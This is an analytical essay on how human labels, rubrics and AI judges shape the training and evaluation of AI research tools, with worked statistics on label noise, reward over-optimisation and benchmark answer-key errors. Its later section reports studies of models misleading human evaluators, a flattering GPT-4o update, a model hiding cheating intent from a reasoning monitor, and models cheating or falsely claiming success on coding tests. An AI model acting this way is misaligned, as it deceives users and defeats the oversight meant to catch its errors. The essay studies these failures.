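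Misreadings, gaps in knowledge, confusing text and unclear instructions account for 37%. A builder should resolve all of these, because nobody would defend her original verdict once she saw the problem. The unclear phrase "most states" in NewsBench belongs in this group. The builder can pick a threshold, write it into the rubric and ask for new verdicts. Another threshold might work as well, but setting one means that everyone answers the same question.

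Different expectations and weights account for another 44%. Baig and colleagues suggest reducing differences in expectations by giving researchers only proposals from their own narrow field. That should help where specialists know something others don't. But it will also raise agreement where they merely share a habit of thought, so a higher agreement rate could come from either knowledge or habit.

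Goldfarb and colleagues accept that experts sometimes disagree deeply and reasonably. In those cases they put the question to a larger group and, if that doesn't settle it, take a majority vote. This gives a builder a label, which she may need for training, but the label is the same whether the vote was five to four or nine to none. Keeping the individual votes takes almost no extra effort and lets the builder give close calls less weight, or leave them out when she grades a tool.

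Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their approach before they start, so that each rating is recorded with the standard behind it. The maker of a crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits that setting. The maker of a general chatbot doesn't know who will be asking, so it can't weight the ratings this way. For these chatbots, Jafari and colleagues suggest that the system should be more cautious or refer the case to a person when experts strongly disagree.

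A builder can find out which kind of disagreement she has by giving her judges some of the same items again a few weeks later. If judges contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, their differences are mostly noise, and averaging their verdicts will help. If they repeat their own verdicts but still disagree with each other, the builder should look for a fact or a rule that would settle the matter. Suppose her judges are philosophers ranking definitions of autonomy, and she finds no such fact or rule because half want a definition that helps doctors obtain consent and half want one that exposes manipulation. She should then report a separate ranking for each purpose, because an average of the two would not suit either one.

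## Using demonstrations, preferences and AI judges

A philosopher can spend an hour writing a definition of autonomy, comparing two existing ones, or listing what any good definition must do, and a model learns something different from each. Training may need thousands of scores, but a philosopher can supply only a few an hour, so the builder also has to decide how much of the judging a second model can take over.

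### What a model can learn by imitation

A model trained on demonstrations learns to give the response its demonstrators would probably have given, so its work tends to be about as good as theirs. It can do better if their mistakes are independent slips. Suppose many philosophers judge whether arguments are sound, and each is right 70% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random. About 70% of the verdicts on any one argument will then be correct. A model that learns these proportions and draws its answers from them will also be right about 70% of the time. If it instead always gives its most probable answer, it will be right almost every time.

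Now suppose that a fifth of the arguments contain a fallacy that 70% of the philosophers overlook. Most of the demonstrations on these arguments are wrong, so a model that always gives the most probable answer is wrong every time, while the philosophers are right 30% of the time. The model still does better overall, getting 80% of the arguments right while the philosophers get 62%. But it does worst where the philosophers share a mistake, and more demonstrations from the same people won't fix that.

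Longer work is harder to average, since nobody can take a majority vote among twenty essays. A model trained on philosophers' essays may still combine one philosopher's knowledge of medical law with another's skill at finding counterexamples. But if none of the philosophers questions an assumption, the model has no example of questioning it to learn from.

Published essays also leave out most of the work. A paper that defends version 2 of the autonomy definition may not mention the four versions its author tried first, or the colleague who thought of the contented victim of indoctrination. If builders follow Forethought's advice to record how researchers work, the most useful records for conceptual work would probably be successive drafts, the objections that prompted each change, and abandoned attempts with the reasons they were dropped, because these show how people criticise, revise and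 give up ideas as well as propose them. Drafts can also serve as preference data, because an author usually prefers the later one. But authors sometimes cut good material for length, so builders also need the reason for each change.

Experts often can't state their methods when asked directly. Goldfarb and colleagues spent several hundred hours interviewing experts for Forum AI's evaluations. They showed the experts real AI outputs and asked what they noticed, what they compared each output with, and what would have changed their verdict, rather than asking only for general principles. A builder could ask a philosopher the same questions about each discarded definition.

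### From choices to a reward model

People's choices between pairs of answers can train a reward model, which then scores answers that nobody has compared. The usual method is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

*P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))*

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. Suppose 75% of readers prefer version 2 of the autonomy definition to version 1. The formula fits if version 2 scores ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, more than version 1. If 60% prefer a new version 3 to version 2, then version 3 scores 0.41 more than version 2. The gap between versions 3 and 1 is therefore about 1.5, so the formula predicts that 82% of readers would prefer version 3 to version 1, even if nobody has compared them. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that takes an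 answer as input and produces a score. Developers adjust its parameters so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

The scores are only relative, so they would be the same if all three definitions were useless. They measure how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. If 95% of readers reject a definition because of a spelling mistake, the formula assigns a gap of 2.94. If only 55% notice that another definition is circular, the gap is 0.20. The formula also puts every answer on a single scale, which hides disagreements about what a definition is for.

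Preferences can take a tool further than demonstrations can, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. A reader may see that a counterexample works even though she couldn't have thought of it. Training on her choices can therefore produce better counterexamples than hers, until she can no longer tell which is better. This advantage is smaller for definitions than for Sudokus, because to see that a definition fails, she may have to think of a counterexample herself, which is much of the work of writing a better definition.

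### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can make judging easier by replacing one overall verdict with several smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small language model on questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own list of 7 to 20 items, and an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, decided whether an answer met each one. In one version of the method, the reward was the weighted share of items met:

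*reward = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ*

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of item *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows how the rubric, slightly shortened, would treat an answer that does the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780 without a warning:

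| Item | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation before giving the lower, safer dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's measurements correctly | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the measurements call for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Doesn't ignore the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

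The answer recommends five times the reference dose but still earns 1.7 out of 5.3, or 32%. This does no harm if another attempt recommends a safer dose, because training favours the attempts that score highest. But if every attempt recommends a dangerous dose, training will favour the one with the best arithmetic.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. They compared several ways of using experts' work, training on about 3,500 medical conversations and testing on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians wrote the rubrics:

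| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall score, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

On this test, models did far better when an expert's answer was used to write a rubric for training than when they were trained to copy the answer. The test itself uses rubrics, though, so the comparison favours them. Better evidence is that a model trained with science rubrics also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. It scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall scores. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being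 concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question, so a builder can't expect one rubric for "clear definitions" to suit every concept.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to research plans. AI models read published papers and extracted from each one the problem it addressed and ten features that a good plan would need. A second copy of the model being trained then graded the plans. This copy was no more capable than the planner, but only it could see the rubric, which made grading easier than planning. Training used 6,872 machine learning problems and needed no new human labels, although the papers themselves contained much human judgement.

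Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and checking rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the problems, and approved 84% of the rubric items. This is a good result for a task where checking a plan properly means carrying out the research. But nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether the preferred ones would have led to better research.

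*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on a modest number of expert-written rubrics produced substantial improvements that carried over to other tasks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group got better results by combining known answers for closed problems with rubric scores for open ones than by using either alone. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that models learn to pad their answers to satisfy rubric items about completeness.

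### Building an AI judge

Rubric training and most large-scale evaluation depend on AI judges. A builder can give a general-purpose model a rubric and ask for scores, or fine-tune a model on human verdicts. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that fine-tuned judges can outperform larger general-purpose models and better resist common biases.

Goldfarb and colleagues use expert judgement to build an AI judge in three steps. First, senior experts explain their verdicts on the same AI outputs, and staff turn the recurring patterns into written standards. A different group of experts then applies those standards to produce a set of agreed labels. Finally, engineers build the judge and revise it until it reproduces the labels as closely as possible. They use ordinary code for steps such as adding up scores, and they must not change the standards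 to suit the judge.

They tested judges on items held back from this process, using F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect judge scores 1. The judges scored 0.81 for sorting news sources into six types and 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. For picking out poor sources, the judge's agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two coding agents that wrote their own rubrics.

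The comparison supports using experts, but it exaggerates their advantage. The agents never saw the experts' labels and had only one round of revision. Forum AI also has a financial interest in the result, because it sells evaluations based on its experts. The expert-guided judge did much worse on whole answers, where its scores for overall sourcing correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

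### How AI judges err

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusual chance to compare an AI judge with both a human expert and the correct answers. It gave AI agents 16 image-analysis tasks from published biology studies. One score compares an agent's results with the original study's. For another, an AI judge uses an expert-written rubric to assess how the agent worked.

A cell biologist checked 20 of the agents' attempts without seeing the judge's decisions. She and the judge agreed on 87% of the 922 rubric items that both decided. But the judge passed 27% of the items that she failed, and failed only 7% of those that she passed. Because most items deserved a pass, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, and the judge's overall pass rate was only two percentage points too high, which hid how many faults it had missed.

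The mistakes wouldn't cancel for a worse tool. If a tool truly deserves to pass a share *θ* of items, a judge with these error rates will report

*0.93θ + 0.27(1 − θ) = 0.27 + 0.66θ*

The judge gives 60% to a tool whose true score is 50%, and 73% to one whose true score is 70%. Because it overrates the weaker tool more, a 20-point improvement looks like 13 points.

A judge that is weaker than the tools can rank them backwards. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this happens on yes-or-no questions if every tool is right whenever the judge is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Tool A gets those 80 and 5 more, and tool B gets those 80 and 15 more. Tool A agrees with the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, while tool B agrees on only 85. Using the judge's answers as the key would therefore rank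 A above B, although B answers 10 more questions correctly. The paper also lists other known faults of AI judges, such as favouring long answers, answers with lists and their own output.

Even a judge that perfectly matched the biologist might not have picked out the correct analyses. Across the 20 attempts, her rubric scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how correct the results were. She gave five attempts with almost worthless results between 74% and 82%. Twenty attempts is a small sample, and the rubric was meant to assess method and reporting, not results. Still, on a task without an answer key, the builder would have had only the rubric scores and might well have trusted them.

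### Correcting a judge with human labels

A builder can correct many cheap machine verdicts with a small number of human ones. The standard method is prediction-powered inference:

*corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the small set*

Suppose an AI judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. Experts check a random 200 and pass 70%, while the judge passes 73% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is about 3 points too high, so the corrected score is 71%. With the error rates from *BIABench*, the 95% margin of error is about 5.1 points, compared with 6.4 using the 200 expert verdicts alone. The correction can make the estimate worse if the expert sample is very small, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items.

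An old correction may not suit a new tool. For a tool that deserves 50%, the judge is 10 points too generous. If the builder subtracts those 10 points from the 73% that the judge gives an improved version, she gets 63%, although the improved version deserves 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the judge's two error rates instead and using

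*true share = (judge's share − false passes) / (1 − false passes − false fails)*

For the improved version, this gives (0.73 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27 − 0.07), or 70%. The calculation works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, so it fails if the improved version has become better at making wrong answers look right.

The formula also tends to be less precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on users' choices between chatbots and found that using the human labels alone would have been more precise in every case. On an easier benchmark, the method beat human labels alone even with a small judge.

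### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any such correction could reduce the need for human labels. The answer depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, the best correction makes each human label worth at most

*1 / (1 − ρ²)*

labels. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the tool, *ρ*² is at most one half, so each label is worth at most two. A builder who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

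If a tool and its judge are each right 95% of the time, half of the judge's alarms can be false. At best, the judge catches all of the tool's mistakes, which are 5% of its answers. The judge's own mistakes are then all false alarms, on another 5% of the answers. In practice, only human labels can show how many of a judge's alarms are false.

The proof assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that the human labels come from a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and uses no information about which questions are hard for the judge. It also assumes the human labels are correct, so it doesn't account for any bias the labellers share. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts match the true ones no more often than the tool's answers are right, which is a fair comparison only when judging is about as hard as doing the task.

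The saving is often smaller than half, and it shrinks as a tool improves. This table applies the formula to a judge with the error rates from *BIABench*:

| Tool's true pass rate | Judge's agreement with the expert | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 366 |
| 70% | 87% | 375 |
| 90% | 91% | 300 |
| 95% | 92% | 258 |

The judge less than doubles the labels' worth in every row, even though it is less accurate than the tool only in the last row. Agreement rises down the table while the labels' worth mostly falls, so a high agreement rate doesn't reliably show how much work a judge will save. In Dorner and colleagues' own tests with right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

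A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the tool, the limit rises from two to four, so it helps to give a judge an answer key, a rubric or some other advantage over the tool. The result applies only to how precisely a builder can measure a tool's average score. It doesn't limit how much a tool can learn from a judge's verdicts, though a tool trained on them can also learn the judge's mistakes.

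### Judgement in prompts and design

Human judgement enters a tool through design decisions as well as labels. A builder who writes a prompt telling the definition tool to look for words that change meaning is judging what causes confusion, and that judgement affects every answer. Goel and colleagues made several such decisions. When early training runs produced longer and longer plans, they limited the length of the final plan but not of the model's reasoning. They also had the grader list each item's faults instead of giving a number, because this seemed to make the scores better grounded.

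This uses expert time efficiently, since one decision can replace thousands of labels, but mistakes are easy to miss. Pan and colleagues compared short instructions with detailed protocols written by an expert in image analysis. With one model, the detailed protocol raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. The average over all tasks rose by only 0.01. They could see these opposite effects because they had the right answers. Autonomy and fairness have no answer key, so if an expert's advice improved a tool's work on one and worsened its work on the other, the builder would need new human verdicts on both to find out.

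She should also record these decisions. When she reads ten outputs, dislikes three and changes the prompt, she has produced ten labels and a reason for the change, which most builders throw away.

### The cost of labels when engineering gets cheaper

Suppose a tool takes 1,000 hours of engineering and 100 hours of expert labelling, so labelling is 9% of the work. If automation cuts the engineering to 10 hours and the labelling still takes 100, labelling becomes 91% of the work. Engineering time has fallen a hundredfold but total time only tenfold, and the total can't fall below 100 hours unless labelling also takes less time. Forethought's claim that human judgement becomes disproportionately expensive is correct in this sense, although an hour of labelling costs no more than before. If an AI judge halved the labelling, it would still take up 50 of the remaining 60 hours, or 83%.

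Faster engineering also makes it tempting to build more versions. If each version takes 10 hours to build and needs 100 hours of new labeling, ten versions would take 1,100 hours, as much as the original project.

A builder could reduce this total by collecting labels early and reusing them. If one set of labels served all ten versions, the total would fall to 200 hours, half of it spent on labelling. If she had to replace a quarter of the labels for each new version, the total would be 425 hours, 76% of it spent on labelling. Collecting labels early therefore helps less the faster they go out of date.

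Some labels stay useful longer than others. An expert's rating of an argument stays as good as when she made it, because the argument doesn't change. Written standards and recorded discussions also remain useful, since they don't depend on any particular model's output. Comparisons between two weak answers lose their value sooner. They can teach a model to avoid circular definitions, but they won't help once every version avoids that mistake. Old test questions lose their value in the same way, as Esposito and Zhang argue.

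An expert study can also be difficult to repeat later. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared AI models with experts on business decisions, notes that adding newer models without redoing the whole study becomes less feasible over time, partly because the organisers lose access to the original experts. A builder who expects to need the same experts again should record their reasons and train replacements while the original experts are still available.

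The builder will need some new labels later, whatever she collects now. An AI judge's errors can differ from one version of a tool to the next, so only human verdicts on the latest version's answers can show whether an old correction for those errors still holds. Old evaluation labels also become less trustworthy each time she uses them to choose between versions. She can collect most of the training material early, but she should still set aside expert hours to check each version she plans to release.

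## Why an excellent tool needs a better signal than a useful one

Some labels will be wrong, however carefully a builder collects them. This hardly matters while her tool is weak, because almost any sensible judge can tell a muddled definition of autonomy from a decent one. The same wrong labels do more damage as the tool improves.

### The ceiling from wrong labels

Suppose a tool judges whether arguments are sound, and a share *e* of the yes-or-no labels in its test is wrong at random. A tool that is right with probability *a* matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

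*measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e*

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect tool scores 90% and a tool with 95% accuracy scores 86%, so the second tool appears to make nearly three times as many mistakes as it actually does.

Builders often improve a tool by reading the answers that the test counts as mistakes. The table shows how many of these are real when 10% of the labels are wrong:

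| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent mistakes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 86% |
| 80% | 74% | 69% |
| 95% | 86% | 32% |
| 99% | 89% | 8% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

Suppose the signal used to find a tool's mistakes misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the tool is 60% accurate, six out of seven apparent mistakes are real and worth fixing. If it is 99% accurate, only one in twelve is, and a builder who changes the tool to "correct" the other eleven answers makes it worse.

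Wrong labels do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose the panel accepts any argument that cites a famous philosopher, and a share *e* of its labels are wrong. A tool that copies a share *c* of the panel's errors, and is right about everything else, has a true accuracy of 1 − *ec* but a measured accuracy of 1 − *e* + *ec*. If *e* is 10%, a perfect tool scores 90%, while a tool that copies 60% of the errors is right 94% of the time and scores 96%, and one that copies all of them scores 100%.

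Strict standards of reliability require even cleaner labels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on questions that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. If 10% of the labels in such a test were wrong at random, a perfect tool would have all four answers in a group of four questions marked right only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

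### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known AI benchmark, has had this problem. It has 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made it, and their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. Epoch AI explains that the makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, then had experts review them in two rounds.

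The first step, filtering out questions that models answer correctly, makes a test harder but also raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%, and the reviewers have to find them.

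They didn't find all the errors. According to AI World, evaluators at the research organisation FutureHouse found explanations in chemistry and biology that misapplied official standards or overlooked important literature. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then rechecked the whole exam with experts and AI models. They judged 668 questions sound as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only an answer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

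One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both models are the same. The answer in the original key was less than 100%, because different calculations on the hardware give slightly different results. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so the key penalised a model that understood the method.

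GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text-only items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, and from 33% to 43% across all text-only items. The ratio of the two gains implies that about 26% of text-only items had a changed question or answer. The team used AI models to help find faults, so the new key may be biased towards models' answers, although experts made the final decisions.

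Wrong keys mattered less when models answered few questions correctly. On open-ended questions, a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong key, so a model with true accuracy *a* scores roughly *a*(1 − *e*) when a fraction *e* of the keys are wrong. If a fifth of the keys are wrong, a model that answers 10% of the questions correctly loses about 2 percentage points, while one that answers 90% correctly loses about 18.

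The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, used it to replace the original exam in its main index. The company warns in its methodology that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. It had used only text questions from the original, whereas 272 of the new questions include images, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much the wrong keys had lowered scores.

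Even a low error rate in the answer key can matter when the model being tested is strong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, and found 63 wrong keys. That is only 1.2% of the questions, but if a model answers those 63 correctly and scores 95% overall, they make up almost a quarter of its apparent mistakes.

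Only hard questions distinguish between excellent tools, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of producing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. If so, a builder needs her most accurate labels on hard questions, where labels are most expensive.

### Choosing the best by a noisy score

Suppose the definition tool writes many definitions of autonomy, and the builder keeps the one her panel rates highest. Each rating is the definition's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. With *n* candidates, the winner's expected quality is

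*expected quality = ρ × m(n)*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between ratings and quality, and *m*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

If the correlation is 0.5, errors have three times the variance of quality, so ratings have twice the standard deviation. For 100 candidates, *m*(*n*) is 2.51. The winner's expected rating is about 5.0 units above average, but its expected quality is only 1.25 units above average, so three-quarters of the apparent gain is error. The winner has an 8% chance of being worse than an average candidate. Choosing from 10,000 candidates raises the winner's expected quality only to 1.93.

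The next table compares this panel with a perfect judge. Each row shows how many candidates the builder needs for the same expected gain in quality:

| Gain in quality | With a perfect judge | With a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 31 |
| 1.54 | 10 | About 570 |
| 2.51 | 100 | About 2.2 million |

If the builder wants only a modest gain, she can make up for poor ratings by generating a few more definitions. But to match what a perfect judge would pick from a hundred definitions, she needs more than two million. At ten minutes per rating, rating them would take more than 360,000 hours of expert time.

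Improving the ratings would take far less work. If nine raters with independent errors judged each of 100 definitions, the correlation would rise to 0.87 and the expected gain to 2.17, with only 900 ratings. On a related point, Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a score in AI development is expensive, but how to do it is much clearer than how to create a meaningful benchmark.

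This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, about monetary policy. In the mild case, the highest-rated definition is worse than its rating suggests, but choosing from more candidates still leads to a better one.

### When some errors are enormous

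Choosing from more candidates can do harm if a few scoring errors are far larger than the rest. Suppose one definition in a hundred exploits a flaw in an AI judge, perhaps by including a sentence that is wrongly scored as an expert's approval. These definitions get score bonuses that vary widely and are much larger than any real difference in quality. If the batch contains any of them, the one with the largest bonus is chosen, and on average it is no better than a random candidate.

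| Candidates | Chance that none exploits the flaw | Expected gain without the flaw | Expected gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 1.62 | Almost 0 |

With the flaw, the gain peaks at about 20 candidates and then disappears. The builder won't see this in the ratings, which keep rising.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If quality is normal, about one candidate in a billion is more than six standard deviations above average. If the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², one error in 36 is larger than 6. A very high score then almost always comes from a large error. But if quality is heavy-tailed and errors are not, as may be true of some research ideas, extreme scores are mostly deserved.

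Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an extremely high reward while being no more useful than before, despite the usual penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future ones might not. A builder therefore needs to know how large her judge's worst errors can be, as well as how often it errs.

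### Training towards what judges miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if training never creates a new error. Suppose a tool makes 20 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones per 100 answers. A judge catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes whatever the judge catches:

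| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Errors the judge catches | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 5 | 25 | 18.5 | 74% |
| After one round | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.25 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 0.2 | 4.05 | 4.25 | 0.59 | 14% |

The first round makes the tool far better, and the second helps a little. After both rounds, the true error rate is seven times the rate measured using the judge. The tool is now useful, but nearly all its remaining errors are ones this judge rarely catches.

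Training can also make subtle errors more common, because a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of training against an imperfect judge. They used one large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people, trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Because they could also score the language model's answers with the gold model, they could see when its scores diverged from those of the smaller models.

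The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. When the researchers picked the best of *n* answers, the change in the gold score fitted

*change in gold score = d(α − βd)*

Here *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If quality peaked when choosing the best of 100 answers, choosing the best of about 5 million would erase the whole gain. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The experiment shows how a proxy can diverge from a known standard, but because that standard was itself a model, it doesn't show how people's judgement fails.

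Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with rewards based on human preferences, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages, or to judge computer programs. Training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the answers more correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

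The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The evaluators had little time, and the models are now old, so the figures don't predict how an expert would do with a current model. But the study shows that ordinary training can produce the pattern in the optimisation argument.

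A commercial product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

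Stricter judging can hide errors instead of removing them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. They penalised it when a second model found signs in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat. Under strong pressure to avoid this penalty, the first model learned to cheat without revealing the intention in its reasoning.

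Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models still exploit weak checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, and both models have successors. The tests also made dishonesty unusually easy to detect, because any claim to have completed an impossible task must be false, and conceptual questions don't allow that kind of check.

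Reviewers may also miss errors because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and saves it in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose. The model under test could see the name and behave well. A reviewer might check the experiment's logic carefully and never look at the filename.

### A stalled tool and a misleading one

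A builder can see a stall in her measurements, but she may not see the hidden misdirection that Forethought fears. If her panel can't tell versions 5 to 10 of the definition tool apart, the ratings level off. She has wasted some time, but she knows she needs a better signal. If the panel instead prefers definitions that sound profound, its ratings may keep rising while the definitions get no clearer, and she'll have no obvious reason to stop.

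The selection example with a correlation of 0.5 shows why the kind of error matters. The best of the 100 definitions was rated 5.0 units above average, of which 1.25 was quality and about 3.76 was error. If the error came from raters' random moods, a new panel would rate the definition only about 1.25 above average. The builder would be disappointed, but users would still get a better-than-average definition.

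If the error came from a shared taste for persuasive prose, a new panel with the same taste would reproduce the full 5.0, so repeating the evaluation would make the builder more confident without correcting the error. The chosen definition would be 1.25 standard deviations above average in quality but about 2.2 above average in persuasiveness.

A tool can become more accurate and still leave its users with more false beliefs, which a builder who measures only accuracy would miss. Suppose the tool improves from 60 right answers in 100 to 66, and users accept all the right ones. If they used to accept 30% of its wrong answers and now accept 70%, the number of false answers they believe rises from 12 to about 24.

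The danger grows when AI systems help provide the signal. Forethought asks how to ensure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink with each generation instead of compounding. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI systems that design their own measures of success, since a flaw in one measure would affect all later research that optimises for it. An early tool that users trust may also recommend itself, making it harder for a better one to replace it.

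These are reasons to expect hidden misdirection, but they don't show how common it is. The cases researchers have documented, such as GPT-4o's flattery, were discovered because somebody could recognise the fault, so the best-hidden cases would be missing from the evidence.

### How far the premise holds

Many people may need only a useful tool. A student who wants to know whether her essay uses "autonomy" in two senses can benefit from a tool that catches most of these slips, because she can reread the passage and decide for herself. A weak signal may be enough to build that tool cheaply. Excellence matters more when people can't check the answer or undo a decision based on it. Forethought gives the example of deciding whether digital minds are conscious, where a mistake could lead us to hand the future to beings that feel nothing or to mistreat beings that do feel.

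A builder can also compare two tools without knowing how good either is. Random label errors don't change which tool has the higher expected score, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A 10% error rate shrinks the gap between the tools' expected scores by a fifth. If both tools answer the same questions, the builder needs only about 1.6 times as many questions as with error-free labels, even when the tools are excellent.

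The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam support this objection. They raised the scores of all seven models in Zhai and colleagues' main table but left their order unchanged, apart from separating two that had tied. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5. So a flawed test was good enough to rank models that got fewer than half of its questions right, but not to measure the gaps between them accurately.

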